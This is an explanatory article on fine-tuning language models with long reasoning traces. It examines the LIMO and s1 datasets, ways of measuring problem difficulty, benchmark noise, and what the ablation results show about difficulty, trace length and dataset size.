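# Fine-tuning language models on long reasoning traces: do a few hard mathematics problems suffice?

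## What long-trace fine-tuning is and how problem difficulty is measured

When given a hard mathematics problem, recent large language models write out their working before stating an answer. This working, called a reasoning trace or a long chain of thought, often runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Long-trace fine-tuning trains an existing model further on problems paired with such traces, so that it learns to write similar ones. Since early 2025, this method has been a standard way to turn an ordinary model into one that reasons at length.

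Researchers disagree about how many examples the method needs and what kind. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., February 2025) reported that a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 817 hard problems, each with a long worked solution, outperformed models trained on a hundred times as many examples. The difficulty of the problems, the length of the solutions, or the great deal of mathematics the model already knew could explain the result. Separating these explanations requires a measure of difficulty, and the measures in use do not always agree.

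### Training on worked solutions

Long traces differ from ordinary step-by-step solutions in structure as well as length. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes short traces as moving straight from one step to the next, while long ones go deeper, try alternatives and return to earlier steps to check them. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a typical example, in which the problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over from the original equation. The abandoned attempt stays in the text, so a model trained on the trace learns to reproduce the detour too.

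Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the procedure that does this. Each training example consists of a prompt x, here the problem, and a response y, here the trace followed by the final answer. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the usual cross-entropy loss for one example:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = -\big[\ln P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \ln P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \ln P_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})\big]$$

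Here θ is the model's weights, T is the number of tokens in the response, and y<sub>1</sub> to y<sub>T</sub> are those tokens in order. At each position, the model receives the problem and the example response up to that point, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of these losses over the response tokens. The sum excludes the tokens of the problem statement, which is called masking the prompt.

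The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. It weights every response token equally, so a ten-token answer at the end of a 5,000-token trace supplies 0.2% of the terms, and nearly all of the training signal comes from the working. A thousand traces of that length contain five million predictions, so "a thousand examples" is a somewhat misleading description of how much the model trains on.

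People seldom write such solutions, and paying experts to do so is expensive. The traces therefore come from distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher model. In the simplest version, a research group collects problems with known answers, has the teacher solve each one, and fine-tunes the student on what the teacher wrote. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) sent 59,029 questions to a Google Gemini model and collected a trace and a solution for each. Some groups keep only traces whose final answer is correct, but Muennighoff and colleagues also kept wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

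In distillation, a teacher model writes the reasoning traces, so replacing easy problems with hard ones usually makes the traces longer and may also change their structure. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, warn that many of its conclusions are only correlational because trace length, reasoning structure, problem difficulty and choice of teacher tend to change together.

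The idea that a few examples might be enough is older than reasoning models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, to make it behave as a helpful assistant. Human judges rated its replies as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, its initial training on a very large amount of text, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to answer in.

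Mathematical reasoning seemed different, and until late 2024 there were few long traces to imitate. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that produced long chains of thought after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes without showing it how to reach them. o1 solved 74% of the problems in a 2024 contest for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI kept the raw traces hidden, but in January 2025 DeepSeek-AI published both its method and its models. Rewarding little more than correct final answers had raised its model's score on the same contest from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces had grown longer during training.

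DeepSeek-AI also distilled R1's outputs into smaller models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that most of these were trained on about 800,000 examples, and that the distilled models did better than small models DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), several other groups soon built their own fine-tuning sets from R1 traces. LIMO is part of this work and shares an author, Pengfei Liu, with LIMA.

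### Four ways to call a problem hard

The most common measure is the pass rate, which is how often a named model gets the right answer over several attempts. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) uses 64 attempts per question, and calls a question hard if the model solves it at most a quarter of the time and easy if it solves it more than three quarters of the time. Muennighoff and colleagues used a simpler filter, discarding every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, could answer. If each model gets a single attempt, a problem that both solve half the time will still be kept about one time in four.

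A low pass rate does not always mean that the mathematics is deep. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, collected questions that had been rewritten with different wording and notation but the same reasoning. On questions that had been easy before the rewriting, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6%.

Trace length is easier to obtain, since distillation produces the traces anyway. Muennighoff and colleagues assume that harder problems require more thinking tokens, and they favoured problems with longer traces when drawing their final sample. One of the selection methods in *OpenThoughts* (2025), a large comparison of ways to build reasoning datasets, likewise keeps the questions that draw the longest responses from a small OpenAI model. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) provides some support for the assumption, finding that models generally fail more often as the problem statement and its reference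 solution get longer, though with considerable local fluctuation.

However, the length of a model's own trace also reflects whether the attempt succeeded. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) examined two models on the MATH dataset of competition problems and found that, for both, wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and correct ones fewer than 3,000. A filter that selects the longest traces will probably keep failed attempts along with deep solutions.

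Another measure of difficulty is the label that comes with a problem. The MATH dataset grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. Elsewhere, the name of a contest serves as a rough grade, since an olympiad problem should be harder than one from a school test. These labels need no extra work to obtain and reflect human judgement, but they are coarse. For example, the last problems of an American Invitational Mathematics Examination are far harder than the first, but all of them carry the same contest name.

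The remaining option is to ask a language model to rate difficulty. *OpenThoughts* has GPT-4o-mini score science questions from 1 to 10 against a rubric for olympiad problems, and one of its filters keeps the highest-rated questions. This method scales to any number of problems and doesn't require a model to solve them, but its accuracy is doubtful. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) compared GPT-4's ratings with estimates based on how a group of models had performed, and found that the performance-based estimates matched human judgement better. That comparison covered fairly easy material, such as grade-school arithmetic, so the ratings may be more or less accurate on competition problems.

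Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that human ratings and model accuracy rank problem difficulty differently. They had 35 models answer the same 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions. Each problem has a difficulty level on a scale from the Art of Problem Solving community, which grades contest problems for human solvers. They then averaged the models' accuracy within each level. If the scale matched difficulty for the models, accuracy would fall at every step up and the rank correlation would be −1, but it was −0.52. Averaging within levels removes most of the noise from individual problems, so the weak correlation suggests a real difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for models.

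Models also differ enormously from one another. Across the same 2,000 problems, accuracy ran from 13% for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 95% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the developer of the Qwen series. As Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, put it, difficulty is "inherently relative to model ability". Both groups handle this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

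$$\Pr(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability (a different use of θ from the one in the loss above) and b<sub>i</sub> the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time.

Li and colleagues estimate abilities of −3.43 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, −0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.81 for QwQ-32B. Mistral-7B-Instruct should therefore solve a problem of difficulty 0 about 3% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 37% of the time, and QwQ-32B about 94%. By the cut-offs in *To Think or Not to Think*, the problem is hard for Mistral-7B-Instruct, easy for QwQ-32B and neither for Qwen2.5-7B. The formula assumes, as a simplification, that all models rank the problems in the same order, so real models can differ more than this.

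Calling a training set hard therefore means little without naming the model it is hard for. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered problems using the model they later fine-tuned, so "hard" in *s1* means hard for that model, whereas LIMO's filter also used reasoning models as strong as R1. Both datasets could be correctly called hard and still contain quite different problems.

### The tests, and how noisy they are

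Three benchmarks recur in this literature. AIME24 is the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest whose best entrants go on to the national olympiad. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999, which makes grading simple and lucky guesses rare. MATH500 is a fixed selection of 500 problems of mixed difficulty from the MATH dataset. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, while experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%. Researchers use GPQA Diamond to see whether training on mathematics carries over to other subjects.

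The table gives the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before fine-tuning on traces, along with the statistical resolution of each test.

| Test | Problems | Score before fine-tuning | Value of one problem | Standard error of one run at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 26.7% | 3.3 points | 9.1 points |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.0% | 0.2 points | 2.2 points |
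| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 49.0% | 0.5 points | 3.6 points |

MATH500 is the most precise of the three tests but leaves only 16 points of room for improvement, which is one reason papers lead with AIME24. Frontier models have since saturated all three. Two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2, already answered 93% of the 2,000 DeepMath problems correctly, according to the February 2026 version of Li and colleagues' paper.

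The last column of the table treats each problem as an independent trial with success probability p, which gives a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n problems. With p = 0.5 and n = 30, this is about 0.091, so a model that scores 50% on AIME24 in one run has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 68%. For the difference between two such models, treated as independent, the standard error rises to about 13 points. Giving both models the same 30 problems makes the comparison more precise, because a problem that neither can solve doesn't affect the difference. Even so, a lead of three or four problems in single runs is weak evidence that one training recipe is better.

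Averaging over repeated attempts removes part of this noise. Kopiczko and colleagues sample 16 answers to each AIME problem and average the scores, which reduces the variation due to chance in individual attempts to at most 2.3 points. The result still depends on the exam's 30 problems, and another year's exam might suit one model better than another. A model may also have seen some of the problems during pretraining, which would inflate its score even after averaging.

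AIME24 has so few problems that it also covers the range of difficulty thinly. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks and rescaled the estimates within each benchmark to run from 0 to 1. On AIME24, the widest gap between neighbouring problems spans 18% of the range, and the five widest gaps together span half of it. The widest gap on MATH500 is 6%. A student model could improve substantially on problems whose difficulty falls inside one of AIME24's gaps without its score changing.

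## LIMO: fine-tuning on 800 hard mathematics problems

LIMO, short for "less is more", is the name of both a small training set and the 32-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on it. They built the two to test the LIMO hypothesis that a small number of demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning in a domain if two conditions are met. Pretraining must already have given the model thorough knowledge of the domain, and the demonstrations must break complex problems into detailed, explicit steps. Ye and colleagues call such demonstrations "cognitive templates" because they show the model how to apply what it knows.

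The hypothesis's ambitious claim is that the number of examples a model needs depends on its existing knowledge and the quality of the demonstrations, and that the complexity of the target task sets no lower limit. The model must also be able to write thousands of tokens at test time, which LIMA's short replies did not require. On this view, fine-tuning elicits an ability the model acquired in pretraining. Ye and colleagues similarly interpret reinforcement learning as a compute-intensive search for reasoning paths that researchers could instead select directly.

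The second premise refers to complex problems, but neither premise makes the difficulty of the training problems a requirement in itself. Ye and colleagues wanted challenging problems because they expected them to draw out longer and more varied reasoning and to make the model combine different areas of mathematics. If that is why hard problems help, an easy problem with an equally long and varied trace might work about as well.

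### Two versions

The paper has two versions with different datasets, and both datasets remain available. Ye and colleagues released the second dataset and model, LIMO-v2, on 30 July 2025, about three weeks after the Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for both versions.

| | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 800 |
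| Difficulty filter | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then several strong reasoning models; no exact thresholds | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four attempts; then a stronger model, 1 to 3 successes in 32 attempts |
| Choice of traces | The researchers' own judgement, plus rules and a language model | A score computed from trace length and keyword counts |
| AIME24 | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| MATH500 | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The July score on AIME24 is 6.2 points higher, or about two of the exam's 30 problems. The more useful change is that the July version gives numbers for how rarely strong models had to succeed on a problem. The February version gives only a "certain threshold", so nobody could repeat that step exactly.

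### How the July dataset came together

According to the February version, the starting pool held tens of millions of problems from collections such as NuminaMath-CoT (problems from high-school to olympiad level, with worked solutions), past AIME papers and the MATH dataset. Ye and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, try each problem four times, and they dropped every problem it solved at least once. A problem with pass rate p stays in the pool with probability (1 − p)<sup>4</sup>, which is 6% if the model solves it half the time and 66% if it solves it a tenth of the time. The step is crude but takes little compute, and it mostly serves to remove the easy problems that make up most of the pool.

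Next, a stronger reasoning model made 32 attempts at each remaining problem. Ye and colleagues kept the problems that it solved once, twice or three times. If p is now the stronger model's true pass rate and the attempts are independent, the probability of keeping a problem is

$$\Pr(\text{keep}) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \binom{32}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{32-k}$$

The table works this out for five pass rates.

| True pass rate | No successes (dropped) | 1 to 3 successes (kept) | 4 or more successes (dropped) |
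|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| 6% | 14% | 74% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 57% | 40% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

The filter removes moderately hard problems well but does little to rank the very hard ones. A problem the stronger model solves 3% of the time has nearly the same chance of getting through as one it solves 10% of the time. The filter also removes problems the stronger model never solves. This loses some of the hardest material, but it probably also removes many problems with a wrong reference answer, since a model will rarely arrive at the same wrong answer.

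The final set also depends on the proportion of easier and harder problems at the start. About 0.5% of problems with a 30% pass rate survive, compared with 57% of those with a 10% pass rate, so the two groups would contribute about equally if the easier problems were a hundred times as common. The four-attempt filter reduces this risk by removing many of the easier problems beforehand. After both steps, 2,125 problems remained.

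Ye and colleagues then needed one trace per problem. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* summarises the procedure, they sampled candidate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and from QwQ-32B. They gave every candidate a score, kept the best one for each problem, ranked the 2,125 resulting pairs and took the top 800. The score is a weighted sum of four measurements:

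$$\text{score} = 0.30\,L + 0.25\,E + 0.25\,C + 0.20\,V$$

L is the length of the trace, a proxy for elaborate reasoning. E is the frequency of tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might", a proxy for exploring alternatives. C is the frequency of connectives such as "therefore" and "since", a proxy for adjusting the level of detail to the difficulty of the step. V is the frequency of words such as "check" and "verify", a proxy for self-verification. All three frequencies are relative to the length of the trace, so a long trace doesn't score higher on them just because it has more words.

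None of the four measurements depends on whether the mathematics is right, so a confused trace with many uses of "perhaps" and "check" can outscore a short, correct argument. Length has the largest weight, and it matters most when candidates are otherwise alike. If one trace has 2,000 tokens and ten tentative words and another has 10,000 tokens and fifty, they tie on E. If they also tie on the other two word frequencies, the longer trace wins. The score therefore favours longer traces twice, first in choosing among candidates for the same problem and then in choosing the top 800 problems.

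The researchers had put more work into the traces in February. They collected official solutions and others written by human experts, AI specialists and models, and discarded any with a wrong final answer. All of the researchers then studied the rest together and described what the good traces had in common: more detail at difficult steps and less at simple ones, gradual explanation of key ideas, and frequent checking. The July score is meant to measure roughly these properties automatically.

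LIMO used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to update all the model's weights. Training ran for 15 epochs, so the model was trained on each of the 800 examples 15 times, for 12,000 presentations in total. The LIMO experiments do not isolate the effect of the number of epochs.

### Scores against larger training sets

The February version has the fullest comparison. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two larger sets. NuminaMath-100k is a random sample of 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT with conventional step-by-step solutions. OpenThoughts-114k has 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. They also tested two reasoning models from late 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview and QwQ-32B-Preview. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

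| Test | Base model | NuminaMath-100k | OpenThoughts-114k | LIMO (817) | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 16.5 | 6.5 | 50.2 | 57.1 | 50.0 | 44.6 |
| MATH500 | 79.4 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| AMC23 | 64.0 | 40.6 | 80.5 | 92.0 | 83.6 | 81.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.3 | 36.7 | 56.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| CHMath | 27.3 | 11.2 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 68.5 | 50.0 |
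| Gaokao | 72.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 62.1 |
| Kaoyan | 48.2 | 32.7 | 54.7 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 51.5 |
| GradeSchool | 56.7 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 76.2 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Minerva | 41.2 | 24.6 | 41.1 | 44.9 | 39.0 | 47.1 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 25.8 | 42.9 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| Average | 49.9 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 72.8 | 66.9 | 61.1 |

AMC23 is an easier American contest, OlympiadBench collects olympiad problems, and Minerva contains undergraduate science and engineering questions. CHMath (a national high-school contest), Gaokao (the university entrance exam), Kaoyan (the graduate entrance exam) and GradeSchool (elementary mathematics) are in Chinese.

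LIMO's February abstract compares its 57.1% on AIME24 with 6.5% for the NuminaMath model. NuminaMath is a weak baseline because fine-tuning on it lowered the base model's scores on all ten tests, and the gap has more to do with its short conventional solutions than with the number of examples. The average gain of 40.5 points in the abstract is also measured against NuminaMath. The average gain is 22.9 points over the base model and 14.5 over OpenThoughts-114k. The model card that Ye and colleagues published with the February release lists most of the NuminaMath scores as "previous SOTA" (state of the art), although QwQ-32B-Preview had reached 50.0% on AIME24 in their own tests.

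OpenThoughts-114k is the more serious comparison because its traces are also long. LIMO leads it by 6.9 points on AIME24. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per problem on the three smallest tests, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the lead. But the lead amounts to only two problems, and another training run on the same data could change it. On MATH500, LIMO leads by 14.2 points over 500 problems, which is far too much for sampling noise to explain.

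The OpenThoughts baseline may not show the dataset at its best, however. Fine-tuning on 114,000 R1 traces raised the MATH500 score only from 79.4% to 80.6% and lowered the scores on Gaokao, GradeSchool (by almost 18 points) and GPQA, even though the dataset includes science questions. This looks more like a problem with the training run or the answer format than a property of large datasets, and later work on OpenThoughts gives a better idea of what the data can do.

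Details of the evaluation matter too. The base model scored 16.5% on AIME24, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same model. LIMO sometimes repeated itself at the end of a long response, and in those cases Ye and colleagues extracted the most likely final answer. This is a reasonable way to assess problem-solving, but it may slightly favour LIMO if the other models were not given a similar allowance.

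The Chinese results support the hypothesis better than the contest scores do. None of LIMO's 817 training problems is in Chinese, yet the model scored 19.5 points higher than the base model on GradeSchool and 25.2 points higher on Kaoyan. Those problems are unlikely to have taught the model the mathematics in these exams. More plausibly, it learned to work longer and check more when applying what it already knew.

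An outside test found similar transfer beyond mathematics. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) compared the LIMO model with its base model on tests that included science questions and logic puzzles. LIMO scored higher on every general reasoning task, by up to 18.1 points. In the same study, training on mathematics with short solutions did not consistently improve general reasoning, so the transfer seems to come more from the long traces than from the mathematics.

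### Trace quality, base model and dataset size

Both versions include ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. To test trace quality, Ye and colleagues took 500 LIMO problems that had human-written solutions and on which their teacher models had performed differently. They sorted the available solutions into five levels. Level 1 solutions mostly list basic steps without checking them, while level 5 solutions are well organised, explain every step clearly and verify their results thoroughly. A model fine-tuned on level 5 solutions beat one fine-tuned on level 1 solutions by about 15 points on AIME24 and 12 on MATH500, and accuracy fell with each lower level.

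How much of this is quality in any sense other than length? The responses of the five fine-tuned models give an indication:

| Level of training solutions | Average tokens per response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 230 |
| 2 | 445 |
| 3 | 4,956 |
| 4 | 4,727 |
| 5 | 5,290 |

Responses at level 3 are eleven times longer than at level 2, and "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively" appear among their most frequent words. Levels 1 and 2 evidently consist of ordinary short solutions, and levels 3 to 5 of long reasoning traces, so comparing level 5 with level 1 mostly shows the effect of the format. Levels 3 to 5 provide a cleaner test because their responses are similar in length, and the improvement across them suggests that organisation and checking matter somewhat on their own. But the researchers assigned the levels themselves, using criteria they had derived from traces they already considered good.

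LIMO tests the knowledge premise by comparing two base models, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the newer one had more and better mathematics and code in its pretraining data. After identical fine-tuning on the February set, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME24 and the newer one 57.1%. On MATH500, they scored 60.4% and 94.8%.

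This is the paper's strongest evidence for the hypothesis. The older model's scores after fine-tuning were still below the newer model's scores before it, which were 16.5% and 79.4%. The same demonstrations therefore do not make all models of a given size reason equally well. The experiment can't show which difference between the models matters, because the Qwen developers changed more between the two generations than the amount of mathematics in training. They also changed the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Ye and colleagues infer the role of mathematical knowledge without measuring it.

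In July they also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and AIME24 accuracy rose with size. The same research group ran a separate experiment on a small model for *LIMR* (2025), which is mainly about reinforcement learning on small selected datasets. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on LIMO's 817 examples left AIME24 accuracy essentially unchanged (16.7% before, 15.8% after), but raised MATH500 accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Reinforcement learning on 1,389 problems chosen to suit the model brought it to 32.5% on AIME24 and 78.0% on MATH500.

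The last of the July ablations varied the number of training examples from 400 to 2,000, and its results fit poorly with the paper's title, "Less is More for Reasoning". AIME24 accuracy was 57.5% with 400 examples, 63.3% with the standard 800 and 69.6% with 2,000. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points from 400 to 800 examples and by 6.3 points from 800 to 2,000, or about 4.8 points per doubling, so returns had hardly begun to diminish.

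Four hundred examples were enough to produce a strong reasoner, but more examples of the same kind made a better one, so the result was not literally "less is more". The experiment supports the weaker claim that a few hundred demonstrations elicit most of the ability, since the first 400 examples added roughly 40 points over the base model and the next 1,600 added 12.

The result also leaves unclear how much ranking by trace score helped. If the 2,000 examples came from the 2,125 problems that passed the difficulty filter, the score excluded hardly any of them, and the best AIME24 result would belong to the set with the least selection by score. If every run lasted 15 epochs, the 2,000-example run also had five times as many updates as the 400-example run, and this additional training, rather than the content of the extra examples, could explain part of the gain.

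### Did the difficulty of the problems cause the gain?

Ye and colleagues directly tested the effect of problem difficulty with three training sets of 500 problems each. Simple-500 is a random sample from levels 1 and 2 of the MATH dataset, Complex-500 comes from levels 3 to 5, and Advanced-500 comes from past AIME exams. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions, so the teacher was the same for every set. Ye and colleagues also checked that the sets increase in difficulty by testing several language models, which became less accurate from one set to the next.

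The model trained on Advanced-500 performed best, scoring 51.5% on AIME24 and 91.2% on MATH500. Ye and colleagues describe the AIME24 result as a 16% improvement from changing only the problems. If they mean percentage points, the weakest model scored about 35%. If they mean a relative improvement, it scored about 44%, and the effect of difficulty was only about 7 points.

One objection is that Advanced-500 and the main test come from the same contest. AIME problems share a format and a set of favourite topics. The contest began in 1983 and had fewer than 1,000 problems through 2023, so 500 is about half of them. Training on these problems prepares a model for AIME24 in a way that training on MATH problems does not, whatever their difficulty.

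The MATH500 scores weaken this objection. Simple-500 and Complex-500 come from the same dataset as that test, so they should have had the advantage on it, but Advanced-500 still scored higher. Something about the AIME problems helped on material they don't resemble, so a match between contest and test cannot fully explain the results.

Trace length is a more difficult confound to remove. When Ye and colleagues checked the difficulty of the three sets, they found that the average length of correct solutions rose with difficulty. The harder sets therefore also gave the model more tokens to learn from. Separating these effects would require a set of easy problems with equally long traces, which the LIMO ablations do not include.

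Huang and Guo (2025), who are outside the group, provide better evidence on the value of the whole selection procedure. In *Input-Time Scaling*, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on LIMO and, separately, on 1,000 random mathematics examples from a later OpenThoughts collection. They required only that the output of each random example contain the phrase "final answer" and the formatting command that puts a box around the answer. Both runs had 240 updates of 48 examples each, or about 14 epochs for LIMO and 11.5 for the random set.

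| Test | LIMO | 1,000 random OpenThoughts examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 61.0% | 63.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 53.5% | 66.7% |

The random examples did at least as well on every test. The differences on AIME 2024 (less than one problem) and AIME 2025 (three problems) don't mean much, but the 13-point difference on GPQA is harder to dismiss. The result gives no sign that LIMO's elaborate filtering for difficulty and trace quality is worth the effort at this scale. Difficulty may still matter, because the random problems may have been fairly hard, and a different teacher, QwQ-32B, wrote all of their traces.

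The result casts further doubt on the OpenThoughts-114k baseline. A thousand barely filtered examples from that dataset's successor gave 94.8% on MATH500, the same score as the February LIMO model, while 114,000 examples from the original had given 80.6%.

Huang and Guo mainly studied the effect of adding invented, often irrelevant character descriptions to the problems. Their best score on AIME24, 76.7%, came from the random set with such descriptions in both training and testing. It is the best of 16 combinations on a 30-problem exam, so it is probably somewhat inflated. They also report that 15,000 random examples did 15% worse on average than 1,000, which seems to contradict the July ablation. But if the larger run also had 240 updates, the model saw fewer than four fifths of its examples, and the comparison was between one partial pass over the large set and many passes over the small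 one.

Length alone does not explain the gain either. *LIMOPro* (2025) presents a method for refining reasoning traces and applies it to the LIMO data. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the refined traces was 11.8% more accurate on AIME problems than one trained on the originals, and its responses were 15.3% shorter. Larger models generally benefited more. A score that weights length most heavily will therefore sometimes select material that hurts the student model. This fits the trace-quality ablation, in which models trained on levels 3 to 5 wrote responses of similar length but differed in accuracy.

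The 7-billion-parameter result also raises doubt about the value of difficult problems. *LIMR* concludes that researchers should choose data that suits the model "rather than blindly opting for more challenging data". The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and LIMO's first difficulty filter had used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Researchers were therefore training the small model on problems that its instruction-tuned version had repeatedly failed to solve, and it got no better at AIME problems.

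## s1: choosing 1,000 problems by difficulty, diversity and quality

Muennighoff and colleagues released s1 at the end of January 2025, shortly before LIMO. Both groups started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and attribute their result to eliciting abilities the model already had. Unlike LIMO, s1 compares training on its 1,000 selected examples, called s1K, with training on the full pool of 59,000 they were selected from. The same teacher model generated the traces for both sets.

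### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The pool combined questions from 16 sources, with just over half from NuminaMath. The rest included olympiad problems in several sciences, 890 AIME problems from 1983 to 2021, and 348 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset. Muennighoff and colleagues also added two small sets of their own, one of probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams and one of brain-teasers from trading-firm interviews. They narrowed the pool in four steps.

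| Step | What the step removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | | 59,029 |
| Error check | Questions on which the Gemini service returned an error | 54,116 |
| Format check | Text diagrams, references to missing figures, inconsistent formatting | 51,581 |
| Difficulty | Questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved | 24,496 |
| Sampling | Everything not drawn, by subject and trace length | 1,000 |

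The first two removals make up the "quality" criterion, so it concerns clean text more than good reasoning. Only 53.6% of the traces in s1K reach the right answer.

The difficulty step cut the remaining 51,581 questions to 24,496. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged each Qwen answer against the reference solution. The step also lets through questions with a wrong reference answer, unlike LIMO's July filter, which requires at least one success. If 2% of the 51,581 questions had wrong references and nearly all of those survived, they would make up about 4% of the 24,496.

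Claude assigned each question to a subject, using the American Mathematical Society's classification with some additions for other sciences. The sampling algorithm then picked a subject at random, ranked its questions by trace length, longest first, and drew one with probability proportional to 2<sup>−rank</sup>. It repeated this until the set was full, with 50 subjects represented. Muennighoff and colleagues say the distribution favours longer traces, but the preference is stronger than that suggests. On each draw from a subject with many questions, the longest trace has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the four longest together have a 94% chance. The sampled part of s1K is therefore close to a list of the longest traces in each subject.

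However, 384 of the 1,000 questions did not go through this sampling, because Muennighoff and colleagues considered their sources reliable enough to need no further filtering. *AIR* (2025), a later paper on selecting reasoning data, gives the same split of 384 hand-picked and 616 sampled questions. The 384 are the AIME and GPQA questions that Gemini answered correctly, and MATH questions that it answered correctly at length. If the 53.6% figure rests on the same grading, about 152 of the other 616 traces are correct, or one in four. The sampled part of s1K would then consist mostly of long, failed attempts, and the model still learned to reason well from it.

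### What the ablations show

Fine-tuning on s1K ran for five epochs in batches of 16, or 315 updates. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same base model on four other sets: a random sample, a sample drawn evenly across subjects without regard to difficulty, the 1,000 longest traces, and the full pool. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in brackets, the 95% interval for the difference from the s1K model.

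| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 random | 36.7 (−26.7 to −3.3) | 90.6 (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0 (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 diverse | 26.7 (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2 (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6 (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| 1,000 longest | 33.3 (−36.7 to 0.0) | 90.4 (−5.0 to −0.2) | 59.6 (−5.1 to 10.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8 (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1 (−6.6 to 8.6) |
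| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap, which compares the s1K model with another model on the same AIME24 problems. The procedure draws 30 problems from the exam with replacement and subtracts the s1K model's accuracy on them from the other model's. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If the whole interval lies below zero, Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the other model is worse.

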